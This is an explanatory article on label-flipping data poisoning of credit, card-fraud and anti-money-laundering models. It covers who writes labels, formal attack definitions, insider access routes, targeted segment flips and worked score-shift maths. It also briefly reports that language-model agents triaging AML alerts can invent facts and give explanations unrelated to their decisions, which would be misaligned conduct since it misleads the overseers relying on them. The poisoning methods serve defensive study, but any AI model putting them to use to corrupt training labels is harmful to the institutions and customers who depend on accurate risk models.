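# Label poisoning in credit, fraud and anti-money-laundering models: hidden errors and systemic risk

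## Where the labels in financial models come from

Banks, insurers and payment firms use statistical models to help decide which loans to grant, which card payments to block and which customers to report for possible money laundering. They build these models from past cases with recorded outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, whether a payment was genuine or fraudulent, or whether an analyst found a transfer suspicious or cleared it. The recorded outcome is the case's label. Someone who deliberately changes only the labels can make a model misjudge similar cases later. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to financial AI, lists this attack as "label-level data poisoning". How exposed a model is depends a good deal on who writes its labels, how long they take to arrive, which cases never get one, and how often they are wrong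 even without an attack. Credit, fraud and anti-money laundering (AML) differ in all these respects, although they share much of their vocabulary.

### Scores, thresholds and error counts

A classifier is a program that takes the recorded facts about a case, called features, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the case is to belong to a class such as "fraud". Features include the amount, the time of day, the age of the account and the applicant's income. Training means adjusting the classifier until its scores match the labels of thousands or millions of past cases as closely as possible.

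A loss function measures the disagreement between the classifier's scores and the labels. Under the common logistic loss, a past payment labelled "fraud" that the classifier scores at p adds −ln(p) to the total loss, so a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. A payment labelled "legitimate" adds −ln(1 − p), so a score of 0.9 adds about 2.30 and a score of 0.1 adds about 0.11. The training procedure adjusts the classifier to lower the total loss, without checking whether the labels are correct. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which are widely used on tables of financial data, lower the loss in small steps by adding one tree at a time. Each new tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier trees.

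To turn scores into decisions, the firm sets a threshold and declines, blocks or reviews every case that scores above it. Suppose a bank tests a classifier on 10,000 past payments, of which 100 were frauds. The base rate, or true share of frauds, is 1 percent. At some threshold, the counts might be as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 70 | 9,830 | 9,900 |
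| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds, 80 out of 150, or 53 percent. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, 80 plus 9,830 out of 10,000, or 99.1 percent. This is only slightly above the 99.0 percent that a classifier would reach by flagging nothing. Moving the threshold trades recall against precision. If the bank lowered it enough to catch 90 of the frauds, and false alarms rose to 400, recall would be 90 percent and precision 18 percent.

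The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two frauds score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate payments score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the fraud has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In practice, analysts compute all these measures against the labels, which can be wrong. If a fraud is labelled "legitimate" in the test data, a classifier that correctly flags it is recorded as producing a false positive, which lowers its measured precision.

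Staff time often determines the threshold for review. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) trained gradient-boosted trees at the Norwegian insurer Fremtind to identify claims that the company later reported for suspected money laundering. They took 2 to 6 percent of claims as a realistic share for investigators to review, and their best model placed nearly two-thirds of the reported cases in that share. But the last test period had only 29 such cases among some 172,000 claims. Reviewing the top 4 percent would therefore mean reading about 6,900 claims to find perhaps 19 reported cases, a precision below 0.3 percent. When positive cases are this rare, the model learns most of what it can about laundering from a few dozen labels, so each one matters more.

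### Credit: the lender's own ledger

Credit labels come from the lender's payment records. A loan counts as defaulted once its arrears pass a fixed age, commonly 90 days. Much academic work uses data from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with private lenders. In *A comparative study on machine learning models combining with outlier detection*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 44,487 of its records and took the labels from the "loan status" field. They treated "Fully Paid" loans as good and "Charged Off" loans, whose borrowers had gone a long time without paying, as bad. Defaults are the minority class, as in most credit data.

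The lender assigns this label, although it depends on the borrower's conduct. Anyone inside the lender who can post a payment, reschedule a loan or write off a debt can in effect change it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), which covers how to evaluate models when outcomes arrive late, states that defaults occur months after the lending decision. A loan can't be given a final label of "repaid" until it ends.

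The bigger gap concerns the applicants whom the lender turns down, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid. The same paper calls this endogenous censoring, since the model's own decisions determine which labels will exist, and distinguishes it from delay. If labels arrive late for reasons unconnected with the model or the outcome, an estimate of the model's performance is out of date but otherwise sound. Endogenous censoring biases the estimate, and waiting does not remove the bias. Some lenders and researchers respond with "reject inference", which adds refused applicants to the training data. Qian and colleagues mention earlier work that ran an outlier detector over rejected applications to find "good" applicants whom the lender had refused for accidental reasons. Labels assigned this way are guesses, but they carry the same weight in training as labels based on five years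 of payments.

For loans that the lender granted, the credit label is the most objective of the three settings, since the money either arrived or did not. The cut-off is still arbitrary, because a borrower who pays on day 89 is labelled good and one who pays on day 91 is labelled bad. Labels can also be recorded wrongly, and researchers tend to trust the status field. Qian and colleagues cleaned their training data by dropping the 0.5 percent of samples that an outlier detector scored highest, but such detectors look for odd feature values and would miss a wrong "Fully Paid" on an otherwise ordinary loan.

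### Card and payment fraud: customers and investigators

A stolen card leaves no missed payment, so the fraud is labelled only when someone at the bank or the customer recognises it. At the bank, a model raises an alert, and an investigator examines it and blocks the card if the suspicion holds up. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar charge disputes it, and the issuing bank returns the money, which is called a chargeback. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) names the chargeback among the most common fraud labels in e-commerce, and *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes labelling as manual work that a chargeback request usually triggers. Unlike in credit, a claim from someone outside the bank can therefore start the labelling process.

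Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay on a working fraud-detection system, from the first fraud on a card to the bank blocking it. The bank blocked 1 percent of compromised cards within an hour and 30 percent within a day; for a large majority it took up to a week or ten days. Some cardholders reported frauds weeks afterwards. Chargebacks take longer, arriving nearly a month after the transaction according to the 2020 survey. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period" and says a firm that suspects a problem may need six months or longer to confirm it from labels.

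These figures measure different things. The first reflects how quickly investigators and customers get a card stopped, the second reflects how promptly customers read their statements, and the third also includes operational delays. The measured curve covers only frauds that somebody eventually found. The delay also depends on a firm's place in the payment chain. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that a bank usually has its latest labels by the same night, while other companies may wait longer.

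Investigators have time for only a small part of the alerts. If a fraudulent payment never raises an alert, only the customer can catch it, and some customers rarely look at their statements. A fraud that nobody notices goes into the data as a legitimate payment, so ordinary label noise, the errors that nobody set out to create, tends to hide fraud. The opposite error also occurs. The chargeback began as protection for buyers whose goods fell short of what the seller promised, and a dispute over a bad pair of shoes can be labelled as fraud.

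It is hard to say how large either error is. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) complain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that confidentiality keeps firms and researchers from sharing results, which probably partly explains why measured error rates for fraud labels are scarce. Even so, fraud detection relies mainly on supervised methods, which train on labels, because methods that work without labels struggle to cover everything that honest customers do.

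### Money laundering: recorded suspicion

AML labels record an investigator's opinion. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which fixed rules scan transactions and raise alerts, and an investigator decides whether each alert is a false alarm or truly suspicious. If it is suspicious, the institution must send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR). The decision to close or escalate an alert is called the alert disposition. It is also used as a training label for models that rank later alerts or suppress the low-scoring ones before anyone reads them. Most alerts are closed as false positives, 90 to 95 percent of them according to a 2023 industry estimate by Datos Insights, quoted in The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026).

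An investigator can, in principle, label an alert quickly. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig, co-founder of the compliance-software firm Flagright, said the average investigation takes about five minutes. The delay comes from the queue, because a team that can handle 1,000 alerts a week may receive several thousand. A court's finding would be the real test of a label, but courts hardly ever make one.

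According to Goldar and colleagues, the insurer Fremtind settles 99.9 percent of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. Their data from 2020 to 2025 contain about 2.5 million legitimate claims, 1,582 frauds, 1,800 fraud investigations that closed for lack of evidence, and 148 claims that the company refused and reported for suspected laundering. These 148 claims carry the same label but vary widely. One concerned an $80,000 sports car with a tampered chassis number, whose electronics matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad. Another concerned a $2,000 television that a customer's company had bought, where the customer could not document the transfer to himself. Over the period, staff also applied the internal code for unproven fraud investigations more and more often.

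In February 2026 the researchers searched Norway's public database of court decisions and found no prosecution of a Fremtind customer for money laundering. The labels therefore lack outside confirmation, though the reports may still be correct. The insurer gets no systematic feedback from the authorities, and banks generally hear little about the reports they file, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022). A cardholder can correct the bank about a payment, but customers cannot do the same for laundering because investigators look into it without telling them.

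*The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) tested AML judgement against verdicts. It gave twelve case descriptions, drawn from real cases, to 80 bank employees with AML duties and 75 business students with no experience of the work. Half the cases had ended in conviction. Participants said whether each case showed suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, and how sure they were. The bank employees were right in 50.1 percent of their judgements (481 of 960) and the students in 51.2 percent, a difference well within chance. Both groups were overconfident by about 19 percentage points. On average, the bank employees saw suspicion 66 percent of the time, both in the six cases that ended in conviction and in the six that did not.

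This result should not be read as a general error rate for AML labels. Conviction requires far more evidence than suspicion, so an analyst who rightly reports a transfer that no court punishes counts here as wrong. The cases were also hard. Eight of the twelve had high-risk marks for customer, product and country, and five of those eight had ended without a conviction, so the official warning signs in those cases were wrong more often than right. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that experience alone makes a disposition reliable, and the lack of feedback is a plausible reason why it might not.

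The labels probably include both false positives and false negatives. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that investigators who see many false alarms may flag a transaction just out of caution, and a British review that Goldar and colleagues cite found firms filing reports mainly to show compliance. Most laundering may never raise an alert. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2020) calls it unlikely that anyone can identify even most of the parties involved. In cryptocurrency, whoever assigns the label may not work for the institution. *Detecting Anomalous Cryptocurrency Transactions* (2022) reports that labelling by hand is costly and that analytics companies do much of it. A firm that buys these labels also acquires the analytics companies' mistakes.

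### Alerts closed by language models

Since 2025 vendors have offered software agents, many of them built on large language models, that do some or all of an investigator's work, with varying degrees of autonomy. FIS, an American supplier of banking software, made an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models available to all US banks in October 2026. The Paypers reports that the agent gathers evidence and recommends an outcome, which an analyst must confirm before any case closes. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design it, projects that first-level alert reviews will take over 90 percent less time. Hans-Georg Beyer of Commerzbank likewise insists that all judgements stay with his team, according to a McKinsey report covered in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*.

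Other products can act alone. Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025) describes a screening agent that can either recommend a decision or close the alert itself, depending on how the client configures it. Flagright's Nadig recommends full autonomy for low-risk alerts. The clearest case at a named bank is Starling in Britain, whose agent investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* also notes that the bank has not disclosed how much of this a human reviews, how many false positives there were before, or whether the agent runs on an outside language model or an in-house system.

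This is still far from the norm. In a survey by the vendor SymphonyAI and the trade publisher AML Intelligence, 76.3 percent of institutions reviewed alerts by hand or with only partial automation, almost the same share as the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Symphony Risk Intelligence uses AI agents to streamline financial crime investigations* (2026). Nearly all the evidence on these agents comes from companies that sell them or consultants who advise on them, and it covers speed and workload but not how often the agents close alerts wrongly. The announcements from FIS, Starling and Sigma360 cover the clearing of alerts but not whether the results later train another model.

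In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) warn that unconstrained language models used to triage alerts can invent facts, source claims poorly and give explanations that do not match the actual basis of their decisions. They propose a system that must cite evidence for each recommendation. In *Chasing Shadows*, which covers computer-security research rather than finance, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) warn that labels from language models can look correct and still contain subtle flaws. If a bank does reuse an agent's closures as labels, a habitual mistake would recur in every similar alert. Human analysts' mistakes are less uniform because analysts disagree with one another, though the experts in the vignette study leaned towards guilt as a group.

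## What counts as label-level poisoning

Label-level poisoning means deliberately changing labels to make a model err. Accidental errors by the people and programs that write these labels don't count. Under Zeng and colleagues' definition, the attacker changes the class labels and leaves the input features as they were. For example, an attacker might change "defaulted" to "repaid" on a lender's past loans to small restaurants, so that the next model scores restaurants as safer than they are. The loan amounts, account ages and incomes in those records would not change.

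### The formal definition

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, write the attack as an optimisation problem. The training set has n records, each with features xᵢ and a label yᵢ. The attacker replaces the labels with new ones, zᵢ, under one constraint:

(number of records where zᵢ ≠ yᵢ) ≤ L

The institution then trains its classifier on the pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ), unaware of the change. The attacker picks the labels that maximize this classifier's error on future cases, within the flip budget L. With two classes, coded 0 and 1, a flip turns the label y into 1 − y (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*). The attacker then chooses only which records to change, since each has one other possible label.

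Nobody can measure error on future cases in advance, so Xiao and colleagues measure it against the original training labels. This assumes the original labels are true, which is a weak assumption for AML because bank employees agreed with the courts in only about half of the test cases described earlier. If an attacker reverses a mistaken disposition, the label becomes correct. For financial data, it is safer to compare a label with what the institution's normal procedure would have recorded without interference, and to consider separately whether that record is true.

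The attacker in this formula wants general damage. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this an availability attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because a model that errs everywhere is useless to its owner. In a targeted attack, the model errs only on cases that the attacker chose. NIST also describes subpopulation attacks, which aim at every case that shares certain features, such as all transfers from one type of business. On tabular data, attackers can do this by flipping labels. They need little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned records grows with the size of the group. A money launderer would have more use for a subpopulation attack than for general damage, since a bank will probably notice and replace a model that fails everywhere.

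A flip budget is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all labels or of one class. In a set of 10,000 payments with 100 frauds, changing 0.5 percent of all labels means 50 changes. If every change turns "fraud" into "legitimate", half the fraud labels disappear. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which tested a classifier of vehicle sounds, the attack relabelled 48 trucks as cars. That was 0.5 percent of the training labels but roughly a sixth of the trucks, which made up about 3 percent of the data. The retrained classifier mistook 95.7 percent of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. The effect is surprisingly large for a sixth of the class, and raising the number of flips to 192 made no difference, so the result may not carry over to other data.

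The harm also depends on how many records the attacker can reach. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) divides the attacker's budget into write access, k, the share of all records whose labels the attacker could change, and the local budget, b, the share of those that the attacker may actually flip. The share of all labels flipped is at most k × b. A contractor who handles 10 percent of a bank's alerts and changes a fifth of them flips 2 percent of the total. A database administrator who can reach 40 percent and changes one in twenty also flips 2 percent. In the paper's experiments on images, wider access usually did more damage for the same total, because the attacker could pick the most harmful records from a larger set. If the same holds for financial data, the administrator is a greater threat than the contractor.

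### Random, one-sided and selected flips

An attacker who flips labels at random needs write access but no knowledge of the model. When one class is rare, most random flips hit the other class. Flipping 5 percent of the labels in the set of 10,000 payments would, on average, relabel 495 legitimate payments as fraud and only 5 frauds as legitimate. The data would then contain 590 fraud labels, 84 percent of them false. Zeng and colleagues describe a variant that swaps labels between pairs of records from opposite classes, which leaves the class totals unchanged.

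In one-sided flipping, the attacker changes labels in only one direction. The attacker must see the current labels but still needs no knowledge of the model. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, uses this version as its example of label tampering, in which someone marks fraudulent transactions as legitimate. Attackers can flip labels in the same direction for different goals. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) relabels malicious records as benign to lower a model's accuracy in general. Someone who wanted banks to block a competitor's customers would flip labels the other way, from "legitimate" to "fraud".

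Adversarially selected flips require more knowledge of the system. The attacker ranks the records by how much harm each flip would do, then flips the labels of the top-ranked records, up to the number allowed. The next section covers the algorithms for this. Xiao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system and its training data perfectly. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let the attacker read the model's parameters throughout training and choose new flips at every round. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge white-box, one with little or no knowledge black-box, and anything in between gray-box.

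These assumptions favor the attacker because the researchers want to measure the worst case. Someone who alters entries in a bank's database before training must choose one set of flips for the whole run. An outsider is also unlikely to know the features the bank calculates from its raw records, such as the number of transfers in the past 30 days. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker with partial knowledge could train a substitute model on the records within reach and use it to choose flips, though they expect this to work less well. Xiao and colleagues also assume that no flip is harder or riskier than another. In a bank, a $200 alert may get one quick look while a $2 million alert gets a second reviewer, so the most damaging flips could also be the riskiest to make.

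Attackers can also choose which records to relabel without knowing the model. In a trading experiment that Zeng and colleagues describe, the attacker ranks past periods by how profitable each would have been and swaps the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable ones. This requires price data and a trading simulation.

### Who can reach the labels

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi list several realistic ways someone could gain access to labels, and most have a counterpart in finance. In one, an employee of a data provider can edit the label field but not the systems that produce the features. An AML investigator at a bank is in much the same position, as is a collections officer who can mark a loan as settled. Such people know their own cases well but usually know little about the model.

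Attackers can also poison labels through the labelling software. An intruder who gets into a case-management tool, or alters a script that converts dispositions into labels, could change thousands of records without touching the transaction data, which is stored in another system. FINOS also warns about data that institutions buy, including credit references and AML watchlists. A supplier's staff, or someone who breaks into the supplier's systems, could change records that the buyer cannot check.

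Customers have the narrowest access. Xiao and colleagues note that when a spam filter learns from its users' feedback, anyone with an ordinary account can submit false labels. A cardholder can similarly influence labels by disputing payments, but only payments on that card. A dispute can only push a label towards "fraud". To push a label towards "genuine", the customer would have to confirm a fraudulent payment as genuine or fail to report it.

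Federated learning, in which banks train a shared model without pooling their data, adds another type of attacker, the dishonest member. According to Zeng and colleagues, the central server may not inspect members' local records. A dishonest member could therefore flip its own labels unseen. It could also falsify its features or the model updates it sends to the server, so it would have little reason to limit itself to labels. For an attacker outside such a scheme, Zeng and colleagues consider label changes harder than adding new records, because they require access to existing data.

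### Neighbouring errors and attacks

The table sets label-level poisoning beside six things that people easily confuse with it.

| | Labels | Features | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-level poisoning | Attacker changes some | Unchanged | A bribed investigator closes genuine alerts on one type of shell company so that the model learns to ignore it |
| Label noise | Some wrong by accident | Unchanged | A tired investigator misreads an invoice and closes a genuine laundering alert |
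| Feature poisoning | Unchanged | Attacker alters training records | Someone raises the recorded incomes of past defaulters, so high income stops looking safe |
| Injected records | Arrive with the new records | Arrive with the new records | A member of a data-sharing scheme adds invented loans marked "repaid" |
| Clean-label attack | Correct | Attacker shapes them | A group repays many small loans taken out under one applicant profile, then defaults on large ones under the same profile |
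| Backdoor | Usually changed on records that carry a trigger | Trigger in training data and again at decision time | Past frauds with an odd payment reference carry the label "legitimate", and later frauds reuse the reference |
| Evasion | Untouched | Attacker alters the new case | A fraudster splits one large payment into several small ones |

NIST's description of label flipping also covers generating new training examples with wrong labels, which the table counts as injected records. The distinction matters because anyone who can open an account can create records, while few people can edit existing labels. Clean-label attacks suit an attacker who has no influence over labelling. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that flipped labels are not "clean" but leave no strange-looking artefacts in the data. In a bank, every transaction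 in a flipped record really happened, so a reviewer has to reopen the case and judge it again to see that the label is wrong.

Some backdoor attacks are also label-level poisoning. An ordinary backdoor attack plants a trigger in the features of the training records. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, for example, does this by setting selected features to a value far outside their normal range. But Zhao and colleagues also describe FLIP, which builds a backdoor by changing only the training labels and is therefore label-level poisoning. The attacker still has to add the trigger to the new case at decision time.

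*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* also involves a looser sense of "training". A tabular foundation model is already trained on other tables when the user gets it. The user gives it labelled past cases alongside each new case, and it predicts from those examples without retraining. The attack flips labels among the examples and leaves the features unchanged, as in the definition, but the errors could begin without the bank retraining anything.

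### Hard cases

In borderline cases, it helps to ask whether the labels are wrong, whether anyone intended them to be wrong, and whether that person wanted the model to make mistakes.

When a cardholder falsely disputes a genuine purchase and the bank accepts the claim, the purchase enters the data wrongly labelled as fraud. This case falls between label noise and poisoning because the cardholder lied on purpose, but did so to get a refund and may not know that the claim will help train a model. The effect on the model is the same as that of a deliberate flip from "legitimate" to "fraud". If a group filed the same false disputes to make banks block a particular shop, this would be poisoning. If its members also made the purchases for that purpose, they would be injecting records as well.

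A borrower who falsely claims identity theft to have a true default erased wants the record changed, but whether a training label is wrong depends on what the lender does next. If the lender marks the loan as "repaid" or removes the default flag, it has flipped a label. If it deletes the loan from the training data, no wrong label remains, though the model has one default fewer to learn from. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi explicitly rule out deletion in their version of the attack. The borrower hopes for a better score, but expects it to come from a cleaner credit history on the next application. The same entry can be a label in the lender's training set and a feature in that application, and this borrower cares only about the feature. As an attempt to mislead a model, the false claim is therefore closer to evasion than to label poisoning.

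An employee who closes alerts without reviewing them will be right most of the time. If 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false positives, as in the industry estimate quoted earlier, closing 1,000 of them unread produces 50 to 100 wrong labels. This is label noise from negligence, because the employee knows that nobody checked the labels but doesn't want any particular one to be wrong, and probably gives no thought to the model. It differs from most label noise because the errors all mark suspicious cases as cleared, as in a one-sided attack. If someone bribes the employee to close one customer's alerts, the wrong labels are deliberate, but the aim may still be only to keep that customer out of a report. The bribery becomes poisoning when the person paying also wants the model to clear similar cases later.

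A fraud that evades detection can enter the next model's training data labelled "legitimate". The wrong label is ordinary noise if the fraudster meant only to deceive the bank about a payment. FINOS warns that fraudsters could exploit systems that keep learning from new data by systematically feeding them misleading information. A fraudster who did so would be creating the payments as well as influencing their labels, so this would be an attack with injected records.

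A bank that changes its definition of default, say from 90 days in arrears to 60, may change thousands of labels at once. The change is deliberate and leaves the features fixed, so it meets two parts of the definition of label-level poisoning. But the labels aren't wrong, because a borrower who is 70 days late has defaulted under the new rule, and the bank wants the model to predict this new outcome accurately. Errors can arise if the bank trains on a mixture of old and new labels without recording which rule applied to each loan, because similar borrowers would then have opposite labels. That is a data management mistake, unless someone mixed the rules on purpose to distort the scores.

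### Documented cases

The sources that describe this threat to finance give no confirmed case of it. FINOS's entry on data poisoning links to research papers, general explainers and a catalogue of attack techniques, but names no bank that suffered an attack. Zeng and colleagues illustrate label-level poisoning with two experiments, one on trading and one on insurance claims. Neither source shows that such attacks have never happened. Zeng and colleagues searched academic databases and conference proceedings, which would seldom include court judgments or supervisors' enforcement actions. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which organisations feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning, but those fears don't show how often it happens.

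The real cases of financial fraud against models that NIST describes are evasion attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. US federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million scheme. These people got the service's model to make the errors they wanted, or came close, without needing to touch its training data.

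NIST also reports on a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 deliberate attempts to mislead it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. If people who tamper with labels behave similarly, they are more likely to flip whatever labels they can easily reach than to calculate which flips would most harm the model.

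The best-known real case of poisoning is the Tay chatbot, which is outside finance. Goldblum and colleagues mention that users manipulated Tay through the data it collected from them. The users supplied new material rather than changing existing labels, so Tay is a case of injected records.

False card disputes and improperly closed alerts are closer to label poisoning, but legal records of them would rarely show whether they were label poisoning. A court can convict someone of lying to get a refund without asking whether the bank later trained a model on the claim. A supervisor can likewise penalise a bank for not reporting suspicious transfers, regardless of how this affected the bank's next model. To confirm a label-poisoning attack, investigators would have to show that the changed labels entered a training set and that whoever changed them wanted the model to err, but few fraud or AML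 cases would give them a reason to check either point.

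## How changed labels become wrong decisions

A false label affects later cases through the scores that the model learns. Suppose 1,000 past payments are identical in every recorded feature, and 200 of them are frauds. The model can't tell them apart, so it gives them all the same score, p. Under the logistic loss described earlier, the total loss is lowest when p equals the share of payments labelled "fraud", here 0.20. If someone relabels 30 percent of these frauds as legitimate, 140 fraud labels remain. The total loss becomes −140 ln(p) − 860 ln(1 − p), and the score that minimises it falls to 0.14. Similar payments next month will be just as risky, but the model will score them lower.

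### The score shift

Let η(x) be the true probability that a payment with features x is a fraud. Let a be the share of frauds that someone relabels as legitimate, and b the share of legitimate payments that someone relabels as fraud. "Fraud" labels then come from two groups, the frauds that kept their label and the legitimate payments that gained a false one. A well-fitted model learns the sum of the two:

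learned score = (1 − a)η(x) + b(1 − η(x)) = b + (1 − a − b)η(x)

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) uses flip rates that are constant within each class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the formula also holds when the rates differ from case to case. Both papers require a + b to be less than 1. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information, so every payment gets the same score. If the sum is greater than 1, riskier payments get lower scores than safer ones.

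A bank that flags every payment scoring above a threshold t will now flag a payment only if

η(x) > (t − b) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.3, b = 0 and a threshold of 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.143. Payments with a true fraud probability between 10 and 14.3 percent get through, although the bank meant to stop them. A threshold of 0.10 suits a bank that considers a missed fraud nine times as costly as a false alarm, because the two expected costs are equal at a 10 percent fraud probability. A threshold of 0.143 suits a bank that considers a missed fraud only six times as costly. The flips therefore have the same effect as lowering that ratio from nine to six without anyone at the bank approving the change.

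If a and b are equal, flips don't change decisions at a threshold of 0.5, because a payment with a true probability of 0.5 still scores exactly 0.5. Menon and colleagues show that this holds even if the flip rate varies between cases, provided that it is the same for both classes at each point and always below one half. Lenders and payment firms look for rare and expensive events, so they often set thresholds far below 0.5. The result does not apply there, which is a reason to be careful with general claims that classifiers tolerate wrong labels. With a flip rate of 5 percent in both classes, a bank would have to raise its threshold from 0.10 to 0.14 to get its original decisions back, and it could calculate this only if it knew the flip rate.

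### When the ranking survives

If the flip rates a and b are the same for all payments, the gap between any two learned scores is (1 − a − b) times the gap between the true probabilities. The gaps shrink, but the order stays the same. The AUC depends only on order, so in the ideal case the poisoned model ranks true frauds above legitimate payments as often as a clean model would. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for models trained to maximise the AUC directly, and shows that this training doesn't require knowing the flip rates.

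The effect of uniform flips therefore depends on how a bank uses its scores. A bank that blocks everything above a fixed score will make different decisions, but a team that reviews the top 4 percent of cases will review the same cases as before, because it uses only the ranking. A bank that knew the flip rates could also reverse the formula, and in the example above it would lower its threshold from 0.10 to 0.07. Natarajan and colleagues used training methods that correct for the flip rates and reached over 88 percent accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

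The ideal case assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit the true probabilities. Neither is certain in finance. Fremtind had 148 reported claims in six years, and losing a third of them would make any model's estimates noisier. Long and Servedio, cited by Menon and colleagues, also showed that simple linear classifiers trained with a common family of loss functions can end up close to random guessing even when the flips are uniform. Logistic regression, a standard tool in credit scoring, is one of these classifiers. The result shows that this can happen on unfavourable data but gives little indication of how often.

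### A running example

Suppose a bank trains a model on 1,000,000 transactions, of which 20,000 (2 percent) are frauds. In Case A, an attacker relabels 6,000 randomly chosen frauds as legitimate. In Case B, the attacker flips the labels of a random 5 percent of each class.

| | Before the attack | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 0 | 6,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of all records | 0 | 0.6 percent | 5 percent |
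| "Fraud" labels | 20,000 | 14,000 | 68,000 |
| True "fraud" labels | 20,000 | 14,000 | 19,000 |
| "Legitimate" labels | 980,000 | 986,000 | 932,000 |
| True "legitimate" labels | 980,000 | 980,000 | 931,000 |
| Learned score | η(x) | 0.7η(x) | 0.05 + 0.9η(x) |
| True probability needed to score above 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.056 |

In Case B, only 28 percent of the "fraud" labels are true, because flipping 5 percent of the large legitimate class mislabels 49,000 payments as fraud. Every payment scores at least 0.05. If the attacker had flipped 10 percent of each class, every payment with any chance of fraud would score above 0.10, and the bank would flag nearly all payments.

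The effect on decisions depends on how many payments have scores near the threshold. To illustrate, the invented figures below divide the million payments into four groups and give the score each group would receive.

| True fraud probability | Payments | Frauds | Score in Case A | Score in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 0.12 | 50,000 | 6,000 | 0.084 | 0.158 |
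| 0.06 | 50,000 | 3,000 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| about 0.006 | 890,000 | 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.055 |

With clean labels and a threshold of 0.10, the bank flags the first two groups, a total of 60,000 payments, of which 12,000 are fraudulent. Recall is 60 percent and precision is 20 percent. In Case A, the second group drops below the threshold. The bank flags only 10,000 payments and catches 6,000 frauds, so recall halves to 30 percent while precision rises to 60 percent. In Case B, the third group rises above the threshold. The number of alerts nearly doubles to 110,000, and the bank catches 15,000 frauds. Recall rises to 75 percent, but precision falls below 14 percent.

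So Case A helps a fraudster more than the other case does, with about an eighth as many flipped labels. But it would have changed no decisions if no payments had a true probability of fraud between 0.10 and 0.143. A team that always reviewed the 60,000 highest-scoring payments would find the same 12,000 frauds in both cases.

That last result again assumes a perfect fit, but a real model falls somewhat short of the best possible ranking. Menon and colleagues give a formula for how a shortfall in AUC on the changed labels carries over to the true ones. With these counts, the shortfall on the true labels is at most roughly the same in Case A and about 3.6 times as large in Case B. Imperfect training is therefore a bigger problem in Case B, where false labels outnumber true ones among the "frauds".

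### Flips concentrated in one segment

Now suppose that 7,500 of the 20,000 frauds are payments to online gift-card shops, and that the attacker makes all 6,000 label changes there. As in Case A, the attacker changes 0.6 percent of all records and 30 percent of frauds. But this time the changes affect 80 percent of the gift-card frauds, so the learned score for gift-card payments is 0.2η(x). A gift-card payment now needs a true fraud probability of at least 50 percent to reach the threshold of 0.10. Other payments keep their correct scores.

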